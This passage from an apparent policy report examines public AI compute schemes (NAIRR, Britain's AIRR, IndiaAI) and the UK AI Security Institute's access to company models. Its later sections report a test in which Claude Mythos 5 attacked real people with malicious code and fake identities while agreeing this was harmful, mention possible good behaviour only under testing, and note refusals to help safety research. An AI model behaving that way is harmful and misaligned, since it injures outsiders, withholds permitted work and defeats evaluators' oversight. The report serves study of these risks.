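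NSF chose these as highlights, so we can't tell from them how the other awards divide, and its account does not include the share of time that goes to safety research. In May 2024 the official priorities included AI safety, reliability, security and privacy, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). By January 2026 the list included "interpretability, security and trust" but no longer the word "safety", though much of the same research could still qualify. Britain's largest awards favour applications, with priority fields including materials, nuclear fusion and medicine, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*.

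### What researchers say they need

The best-known survey on this question predates ChatGPT. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses what appears to be the same survey, which ran in mid-2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people in the United States. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

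When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they did not have enough compute. When asked what the government should provide, more chose grants than compute. NAIRR and AIRR offer computing time but no money for salaries. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year.

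The heaviest users of compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it. Gelles and colleagues warned that these researchers might be the most motivated to seek out a new public resource, so a program meant to reduce inequality could increase it. NAIRR's preference for experienced teams makes this outcome more plausible, while its start-up awards make it less so. Testing the warning would require data on how much compute successful applicants had before they applied.

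The survey's age limits how well it reflects current needs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that foundation model papers grew from 2% of those accepted at eight major conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Many researchers who were content with their compute in 2022 have probably moved into work that needs more.

Newer surveys are smaller and focus on compute. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The team recruited through social media and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with complaints. But Hao and colleagues,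 who surveyed 229 lead authors and analysed thousands of papers, also found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. A grant of 50,000 GPU hours would cover about a hundred five-day sessions on four GPUs. Neither survey can show whether researchers would still rather hire people first.

### Does more compute lead to better research?

No published study appears to identify the causal effect of public compute on research. NSF says NAIRR enabled work that many teams would have found difficult or impossible without it. ACCESS, NSF's older program for sharing scientific computers, lists 4,542 publications that cited it between September 2022 and June 2026. Neither source compares users with similar researchers who did not get public compute.

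A convincing evaluation could follow applicants whom reviewers narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected over time. The two groups should be similar at the start, so later differences in their research would mostly reflect the award. NAIRR has hundreds of accepted and rejected proposals, so it may already have the records for such a study. Antypas argues that a full version of NAIRR will need long-term assessments.

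The closest evidence so far covers compute in general, regardless of who paid for it. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language processing conferences. They estimated each paper's computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs it reported by the speed of each one. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing capability had 84–90% of the total capability but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjustment for factors such as year and topic, papers with ten times the capability ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

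That weak relationship doesn't show that public compute makes little difference. Only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail for the main analysis, and all of them had been accepted by a leading conference. Any project that never started for lack of compute produced no paper to count. Papers can also understate the compute they used. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, 46% of the authors reported using more GPUs than the paper indicated, partly because some experiments were not published.

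Hao and colleagues also found that papers that used more compute tended to get more citations and were more likely to be accepted. They acknowledge that reputation and institutional resources may explain some of this, since a famous laboratory can attract both compute and readers.

Citations are a poor measure of whether research disperses power. However many people cite it, the Louisiana team's finding about coding assistants matters because it exposed a weakness that companies had reason to keep quiet. Nobody has shown how many such findings depended on public compute.

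### Is "one level down" from the frontier enough?

In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, accepted that the agency would be "priced out of" the most powerful machines. According to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, she argued for broad access "one level down" from the frontier, as long as researchers stayed within "shooting distance" of it, because otherwise they could not go from testing an idea to trying it at full scale.

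Most published research on foundation models needs much less than that. Hao and colleagues classified about 49% of the papers as studies of how finished models run and 36% as work on adapting them. Only 13% dealt with pretraining, the stage that needs the most compute. These shares partly reflect what researchers can afford, but they also show that much useful work is possible on small machines. Open-weight models help make it possible because someone else has already paid for the training.

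Even pretraining can be worthwhile on a small scale. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out how to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days on four A100 chips. A grant of 50,000 GPU-hours would cover 28 complete runs, enough to test changes to the training one at a time. Companies racing to release products may skip such tests. For example, researchers first credited the success of CLIP, OpenAI's model for images and text, largely to its training objective. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that the objective mattered less than researchers had thought.

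Some researchers need to study a very large model but don't need to train one. Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric is meant to let scientists examine and alter the internals of models with up to a trillion parameters. One shared installation can serve many teams that couldn't run such a model on their own.

Researchers need frontier-scale compute when they study the effects of scale. A training method that works on a model with a billion parameters may lose its advantage on one a thousand times larger, and some abilities or faults may appear only in the largest models. Researchers who want to reproduce a company's claims about how it trained a frontier model also need compute comparable to what the company used.

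Public grants still fall well short of this. The largest British award, 1.4 million GPU hours, is about 2% of the 69 million needed for the example run of 10²⁶ operations. It would cover roughly half of the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model from late 2024. Du estimates that training at $5.4 million, which would buy about 2.7 million hours at $2 each. American academics are further away. The main federally funded systems on NAIRR's January 2026 list had about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation across five machines. Even if one project could use them all, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost six years.

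So Zegura's claim holds for most current research, but it is doubtful for work on how AI changes with scale. Companies may also gain the most from any academic idea shown to work on a public machine, because they have far more compute.

The gap may also widen. Allen and Taufer cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, a grant equal to 2% of the compute for a frontier training run would equal only about 0.4% a year later. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic suggest that some leading models have needed less compute than this trend implies, so the gap may grow more slowly. Zegura did not quantify "shooting distance", but NSF could make the idea testable by setting a minimum size for its largest grants, such as 1% of a current frontier training run, and updating it each year.

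## How much of the money returns to the dominant firms?

Nearly every public compute scheme pays a dominant firm for something, usually chips. If a government buys a supercomputer, it pays the chipmaker once and then decides who uses the machine for as long as it runs. If it subsidises rented computing time instead, it has to keep paying, and the provider still owns the hardware when the subsidy ends.

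Public compute can benefit the firms that use it as well as those that supply it. Davies and Vipra (2024), in *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, a briefing for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, warn that private firms may gain by using public facilities or by commercialising research done there. Their warning covers gains by any private firm, but the effect on concentration depends on which firms gain. A subsidy that helps a small company win customers from a large one disperses power, even though the money goes to a private firm.

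### Chips, cloud, software and staff

A government buying AI chips has few suppliers to choose from, and Nvidia is by far the largest. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, some of whom said that governments weaken their bargaining position by asking for hardware specifically for AI, because fewer companies can bid. A computing centre that also runs weather or physics simulations can consider more kinds of machine.

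Renting compute also sends money to a second group of dominant firms, the cloud companies. Amazon has 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that these firms profit whichever AI developer wins, because most developers rent machines from them. Cheaper models might not hurt the cloud companies, since lower prices may attract enough new users to keep their data centres busy. The argument fails if demand grows too slowly to pay for them. If it holds, a public grant to a start-up could make the market for models more competitive and still raise the cloud companies' income.

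Software can tie a public supercomputer to one supplier for longer than its chips do. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, often need rewriting before they run on other companies' chips. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, report that the designers of Dawn, a British supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Dell and Intel partly to avoid this. Intel's equivalent software is open source and can run on other companies' chips. But Isambard-AI, the larger British machine, uses Nvidia chips, so the choice diversified only part of Britain's public computing capacity. The US Department of Energy has had more success with portable software, which Davies and Vipra credit for smooth moves between several generations of hardware.

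Dominant firms can also benefit from public funding through staff training. Many governments rely on hardware companies to teach their engineers how to use large numbers of chips, and Davies and Vipra warn that incumbents could exploit this. Canada has put public money into research institutes that train AI specialists and help businesses and public bodies adopt the technology. This spending builds knowledge outside the largest firms, but that knowledge can move to those firms if they hire the graduates.

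### Where the money goes in four kinds of scheme

*Computing Commons* sorts public compute into four types. The first two columns below follow its classification, and the others show who gets paid and who has control.

| Family | Examples | Who receives the money | Who controls the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, generalist | US Department of Energy supercomputers, EuroHPC | chipmakers and system builders, then operating staff and energy suppliers | a public laboratory or research body |
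| Direct, AI-focused | Britain's AIRR, the NAIRR pilot | mainly suppliers of AI chips and systems | a public body, except where companies donate access |
| Decentralised | China's city-owned data centres, India's Open Cloud Compute | many local operators, which buy from the same few chipmakers | a city or a small company |
| Market-based | IndiaAI, Chinese city vouchers | existing cloud providers and their suppliers | the provider |

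Buyers of general-purpose supercomputers can choose more freely among suppliers, but the machine they get may not suit AI research. Britain's ARCHER2 has no GPUs, and some of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed now consider it the wrong choice because it is badly suited to that work. An AI-focused machine avoids this problem but makes the buyer more dependent on the dominant chipmaker.

Decentralised schemes spread the income from running data centres, but they don't change who designs and makes the chips. Nobody has yet tried one at national scale with very large investments.

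Market-based schemes are quick to start, and the provider bears much of the risk that hardware becomes obsolete. They are also the schemes most at risk of merely subsidising incumbents. Some interviewees described governments as expensive middlemen between large domestic companies wanting to train models and large foreign companies selling the chips. If an incumbent uses the money to expand, the market can become more concentrated, as in the earlier HHI example of a state paying the largest firm.

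Davies and Vipra list the NAIRR pilot under direct provision, while Sitaraman and Parek call it outsourced provision because companies donate most of its resources. The funding supports the second description. Davies and Vipra report that the pilot combined $30 million of federal funding with $80 million in private contributions, so companies supplied almost three-quarters of its value.

### Following the IndiaAI subsidy

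In March 2024, India's cabinet approved about ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The government set aside 44% of this for compute, according to *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024). It had planned to build a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs with private partners, but chose instead to subsidise the use of chips that companies own.

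Companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. Communications Today reports that work goes first to the lowest bidder, then to the next-lowest bidders in turn as capacity runs out. Approved users choose the chips they want. According to a reply in India's upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2025), the average lowest bid was ₹115 per GPU hour and the government contributes up to 40%. Sitaraman and Parek report that providers still own the machines and offer the discounted rates for an initial 36 months.

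After a second round of bidding, the scheme had attracted more than 34,000 GPUs, over three times the original target, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, puts the total by February 2026 at over 38,000, plus 1,050 of Google's TPU chips.

The largest early award shows where the money went. Sarvam, a start-up building an Indian language model, received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips from the cloud company Yotta. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* gives the bill as ₹2.467 billion (about $29 million) and the subsidy as ₹987 million (about $11 million), which is exactly 40%. veda.ng, a personal website that collects parliamentary answers and press reports, says that the contract lasted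 six months. The hourly price is therefore easy to check:

4,096 chips × 180 days × 24 hours ≈ 17.7 million GPU hours

₹2.467 billion ÷ 17.7 million ≈ ₹139 per GPU hour

That matches the lowest six-month bid for this type of H100 in the price list PIB published in January 2025, so Yotta seems to have charged the tender price, with no extra margin for a subsidised customer.

The next payment is to Nvidia. Yotta committed 9,216 Nvidia chips to the scheme, according to Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission*. The price Yotta paid is private. If an H100 cost $25,000, Sarvam's 4,096 chips would have cost about $102 million, and the public subsidy would cover around 11% of that. On this assumption, India's money helped make a large order from Nvidia worthwhile but paid for only a small part of it. Sarvam's whole six-month bill would cover about 28% of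 the cost of the chips. At that rate, Yotta would need about 15 more months of full use to recover the rest, not counting electricity and other running costs.

At the cloud layer, the main recipients are Indian. NeGD (2025), the government's digital agency, lists ten companies in the first round, including Yotta, Tata Communications and Jio Platforms, which belongs to Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group. Das (2025), in *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms*, reports that these three supply most of the GPUs and are growing quickly as a result. The scheme therefore builds up alternatives to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though some belong to India's most powerful business groups. Yotta had 79% of the chips at the first three providers to connect to the government's portal. American firms also have some role in the scheme. One bidder, Locuz, offered Amazon's AI chips under the names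 Amazon uses for its rented machines, which suggests that it would be reselling Amazon's cloud.

The subsidies are also concentrated among a few users. Outlook Business reported ₹1.12 billion in subsidies for the whole scheme at the time, and Sarvam's award made up 88% of it. Later, the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) found that over 85% of more than ₹11 billion had gone to Indian generative models. The government selected 12 teams from over 500 proposals to build these models. Most are start-ups that compete with much larger foreign developers, so this part of the scheme may disperse power the most. It does little for universities and small companies that want to do other kinds of work.

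These sums have probably been committed but not yet paid. Takshashila describes the ₹11 billion as disbursed, but its own budget table shows the entire mission spending ₹192 million in 2024–25 and expecting to spend ₹8 billion in 2025–26. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, the official register of awards, describes its total of ₹13.3 billion as "allocated". Many of the chips may also be idle. veda.ng cites a press report of a letter in which IndiaAI told its providers that users were running only 7,418 of 33,099 committed GPUs. Providers that bought chips for the scheme would bear much of the loss from idle chips, so they may not simply be profiting at public expense.

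The advertised discounts are a poor guide to what the public gained. In PIB's price list, the company E2E offers one H100 for ₹170 an hour and a set of eight for ₹1,360, the same price per chip. Yet the list shows a 65% discount for the first and 88% for the second, because it compares them with very different "market prices". An evaluation would need prices from real contracts for the same chips over the same period.

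### The dispute over NAIRR

The American argument about value capture began before the NAIRR pilot existed. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, another research organisation, sent their objections to the federal task force designing it. AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021) explains that they believed the government could not build enough infrastructure of its own in the short or medium term. They expected that it would have to license machines from the large technology companies, which would entrench the power the programme was meant to reduce. They wanted Congress to consider other uses for the money and to allow more democratic debate about whether to develop AI systems at all.

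*Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill, answered critics of this kind. Three members of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had led the call for NAIRR, wrote it with a co-author. They argued that power over AI research was already concentrated and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. New PhDs with AI expertise had once been equally likely to enter universities and industry, they wrote, but were now twice as likely to choose industry, where companies could direct or veto their research. They proposed cloud credits as a first step while the government built public machines for the long term, and noted that many universities had found commercial cloud services three to eight times as expensive as building their own systems.

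Both sides expected NAIRR to start on company machines. They disagreed about whether this stage would end, and whether it was better than no programme at all. To make its case, AI Now must show that NAIRR makes researchers more dependent on the large cloud companies than they would otherwise have been, since many would have used those companies' machines anyway. The Stanford group must show that NAIRR leads to independent research that would not otherwise have happened, and that public machines eventually replace the credits.

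Companies supplied much of the pilot, as AI Now predicted, but they put in more than the government did, so the pilot was not mainly a transfer of public money to cloud firms. The risk is that companies gain customers and influence through their donations. Spare computing time may cost a company little, and a researcher who builds a project on its cloud may become a paying customer when the award ends. Companies also have seats on the committee that allocates the machines.

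Hundreds of research teams have used the Stanford group's first stage. The second has barely begun, since NAIRR's new operations centre adds little compute. No published study tracks whether NAIRR users, after their awards end, stay with the donor, move to a public machine or stop the work. AI Now's claim about dependence is therefore plausible but unproven, though it becomes harder to dismiss with each year that donated credits substitute for public machines.

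### Could the state build and run its own?

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University proposal, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) want the US government to stop relying on donations and contractors. They call NAIRR "not truly public" and propose data centres, datasets and models that the government would own and operate alongside private ones. They would also regulate the private AI industry somewhat like a public utility.

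Their main concern is dependence on a sole supplier, which can raise its prices or refuse service because its owner disagrees with government policy. They give the example of Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. A public alternative would help even if the government seldom used it. If a public laboratory could do a job for $10 million, a company that wanted the contract could no longer charge $15 million. Government engineers who build AI systems themselves would also be better at spotting a bad offer.

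All of this assumes that the government can build a credible alternative, which Lockwood doubts in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and used to work on government supercomputing, so he or she has both relevant experience and a commercial interest.

Lockwood's biggest objection is staffing. AI specialists can earn so much in industry that the government would have to pay some of them more than the president, and many would still dislike its slow decisions and tolerance of poor performance. Government funding is also unreliable. When Congress fails to pass a budget, a public data centre might stand idle, which a private owner would not accept. Lockwood doubts that a leading government supercomputer could fully train a trillion-parameter model, as opposed to running a few training steps for a paper. Lockwood thinks a parallel frontier programme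 would be a very expensive way to do what industry already does.

Britain's experience supports the worry about budgets. The government elected in 2024 shelved a supercomputer expected to cost around £900 million, then within months promised new investment. Davies and Vipra recommend ten-year funding plans that leave room to change the technical details. Longer plans would also help recruitment, since few specialists will leave a good job for a project that may be cancelled after the next election.

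Lockwood's favourite counterexample partly supports public ownership. The Department of Energy and NSF have run successful computing programmes for decades by working with outside organisations. For instance, the contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which houses the government-owned supercomputer Frontier. A contractor need not follow civil-service pay scales, while the government still decides what the machine is used for. This arrangement falls short of Sitaraman and Pascal's ideal of a system that the state operates itself, and it leaves much of the expertise outside the civil service. But it shows that a government can own a leading machine without directly employing everyone who runs it.

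Much depends on what the public system has to do. Lockwood's objections are most convincing against the proposal that the government train its own frontier models for safety research, because staying at the frontier takes constant experiments as well as one successful training run. They are less convincing against a modest public service. Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which Sitaraman and Parek describe as small by private standards, already gives researchers and companies another source of compute.

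### Conditions, open standards and competition law

Public buyers can set terms even for suppliers they cannot replace. Davies and Vipra suggest that public facilities reserve some capacity for testing hardware from smaller firms and buy systems with standard, replaceable parts. They also want independent bodies to allocate resources, and waiting periods before officials take jobs with companies they dealt with. A machine that combines too many kinds of chip is hard to run, which limits how much a facility can mix hardware.

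Terms for users are more common and usually require them to publish their results. Openness prevents one company from keeping publicly funded research to itself, but it also lets the largest companies use that research for free. Profit-sharing and public shareholdings would return some of the gain to taxpayers, but governments have rarely tried them. India may be an exception, since veda.ng cites reports that Sarvam's subsidy was debt that could convert into a government stake of 1–2%. If so, the public would share in Sarvam's success, though a stake that small would give the government almost no say in the company's decisions.

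Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* proposes that cloud companies let customers move their data promptly and free of charge, and adopt open standards so that one customer can use several clouds at once. A 1996 law similarly requires American phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switch carriers. A laboratory that can move its files in a day may still need months to rewrite its software, so Davies and Vipra also suggest requiring fair access to technologies like CUDA.

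Utility-style regulation goes further. Nondiscrimination rules would require a cloud company to serve rival AI developers on the same terms as its own AI division. Structural separation would forbid a company from owning both a cloud business and an AI developer. Sitaraman and Pascal compare separation to laws that stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, since a railway could otherwise overcharge competing mines. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* proposes making Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses.

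Lockwood considers the railway comparison weak because coal is useful without any particular railway, whereas a data centre is useless without chips, and because the AI industry could move to countries with lighter rules. Relocation matters less if the rules cover every company that sells to American customers, wherever its data centres are. A better reason for caution is that separation could raise costs, since some of these firms' efficiency comes from designing chips, data centres and models together. Neither proposal includes an estimate of that cost.

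Existing competition law can be applied to AI without a new theory, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. In the meantime, as the AI Now Institute points out, Google had built its Gemini model into the search engine, which gave the model millions of ready-made users. Cloud regulation also faces a political obstacle, because few voters notice which company's data centre they are using.

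Procurement is the only one of these tools that a compute agency can use without waiting for a legislature or a court. India will have a chance to use it when the first 36-month terms begin to expire, in early 2028 at the earliest. IndiaAI could make renewal depend on how easily users can move their work to another provider, and test this by asking a few users to switch.

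## What can a publicly funded safety institute learn about company models?

Buying compute does little to help outsiders study a model that its developer keeps private. A government can only do that with access to the model itself. Testers with access can learn things that only the developer would otherwise know, such as how much the model could help a hacker or how easily users can get around its safeguards. Those findings can inform new rules, and if the testers publish them, the public can use them to check the company's claims.

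In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Some experts suspected a marketing strategy, and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, said that nobody could independently verify the abilities of a model that was not public. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), however, had early access, and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the model had substantially exceeded the trends it had measured in earlier models.

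### Money, staff and legal basis

Britain founded UK AISI in November 2023. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI. The equivalent agency in the US Commerce Department gets $10 million. The British government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three years at its current budget. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

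Anthropic spends more on compute and infrastructure in a day than UK AISI spends on everything in a year, going by Josh You's estimate of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. But testing a model costs far less than developing one. UK AISI has also had less trouble recruiting than Lockwood's criticism of public AI projects would suggest. It has more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join.

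UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Britain has no comprehensive AI law, and the AI bill that many people expected from the government has not appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The United States began in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed memorandums with no legal force, as Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

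### From access agreement to published finding

A company can limit a voluntary test at every stage.

| Stage | What the institute does | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | negotiates access before release | refuse, or leave out a particular model |
| Access | connects to a version of the model, ideally with its filters off | delay access, supply an unfinished version, keep the filters on or hide the model's reasoning |
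| Testing | runs its tests and compares the model with human experts | release the model before the slower tests finish |
| Feedback | tells the company about flaws | fix all, some or none of them |
| Publication | decides what to tell the public | demand confidentiality in return for access |

Companies have these options because no legal duty rules them out, though they have not necessarily used them all. The first option has the clearest recorded use, since Anthropic has left UK AISI out of testing for at least one model.

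The kind of access matters as much as its timing. Developers usually put filters around a model to block dangerous requests. If a tester asks for help with a cyberattack and gets none, the model may be incapable of helping or a filter may have blocked the request. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute, unlike ordinary customers, can switch off companies' cyber filters because the companies trust it as a testing partner. The institute has also examined a model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, which ordinary customers can't see.

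A tester may also receive a version that differs from the final product. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The team found no confirmed sabotage, but that snapshot and another Claude model often refused to help with safety research. If a company keeps training a model after handing over a snapshot, the results may not apply to the version it sells.

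UK AISI's tests range from automatically graded question sets to "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into on its own. Experts also try to defeat the model's safeguards, and some studies compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Studies with human participants take time to organise, so their results are the ones a company is most likely to miss if it releases a model in a hurry.

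The institute does not make public everything it learns. UK AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, and according to Mint its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Even Parliament has had trouble getting answers. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the Commons committee he chairs had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a response. The date the institute eventually proposed fell in a parliamentary recess.

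### What two years of tests revealed

UK AISI's main public account of its findings is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though UK AISI had seen no model attempt this spontaneously.

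On difficult open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. In another study, people with no scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the model group did.

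The figures went out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, and two newer models then exceeded both trends.

Officials with access to results like these can follow the technology without waiting for companies to describe it. The public learns less, because the report pools the results and deliberately avoids comparing developers. UK AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. The report doesn't name the two models, though a hospital choosing between suppliers would want to know which they were. Readers therefore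 learn about AI in general, but the report puts little pressure on any one company.

### The Mythos 5 incident

UK AISI gave much more detail about a test that went wrong in July 2026. It had asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times. In ten runs, the models went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

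The testers were partly to blame. They had left internet access open, had no system for watching the runs as they happened, and had set up some tasks so badly that they wrongly appeared impossible to complete within the rules. They also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when an alert flagged unusual data leaving the system. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and later said it planned to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

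The cause was still unclear, so UK AISI (2026) published a further investigation on 23 October. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the edit did not reduce the rate of attacks, and the model often went ahead despite agreeing that attacking would cause harm. It sometimes mistook a real target for a simulated one, but never the reverse. UK AISI took this pattern as a sign of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's reasoning is biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

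Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations differed on why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models more often realised they were being tested. The second would be a problem for all testers, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

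Independent testing can add this kind of knowledge. The public could not have run the experiment, because nobody sells Mythos 5 in the form that UK AISI used. Without a second group of researchers, Anthropic's explanation of its own model's behaviour would have been the only one. But most of the 17 actions came from a single run under unusual conditions, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

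### The access dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September, four weeks after the incident report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Byrne that month. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so at least one American company was still giving it access.

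On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and an unnamed American official defended it as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

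The request is less certain to be the reason for what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, while Mint says only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The US government had already restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 through an export order in June, so Anthropic had reason to be careful. There is no public evidence that the company was punishing UK AISI for its report on Mythos 5, and it kept the new model from every other foreign organisation too. But an institute that depends on goodwill has to consider that it could be punished in this way whenever it decides what to publish.

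On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. His example did not confirm the reported reversal, because Google makes Gemini and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list all the other models and said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest ones. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

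Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By then Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks, and there appears to be no public confirmation that UK AISI has tested it.

### Have the findings changed a release?

UK AISI's tests have led companies to improve safeguards, but no company appears to have publicly delayed or cancelled a release because of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the department then responsible for the institute, says companies fixed flaws with the institute's help before their systems were widely used.

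The department had an interest in showing that its money was well spent, and it gave no count of the repairs. It also celebrated the 40-fold rise in the effort needed to break a model's safeguards, but companies have their own security teams and their own reasons to prevent misuse, so some of that rise may have happened without UK AISI. UK AISI could show its contribution more clearly by publishing how many serious flaws it reported, how many the company fixed before release and how many fixes worked when it retested them. It could publish these counts without describing the flaws.

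The Mythos 5 findings came too late to affect that model's first release, because Anthropic had been supplying it to approved organisations since June. The clearest practical changes were at UK AISI, which tightened its controls on internet access and began adding live monitoring. A company might have postponed another model after a bad result, but confidentiality would make that hard to discover.

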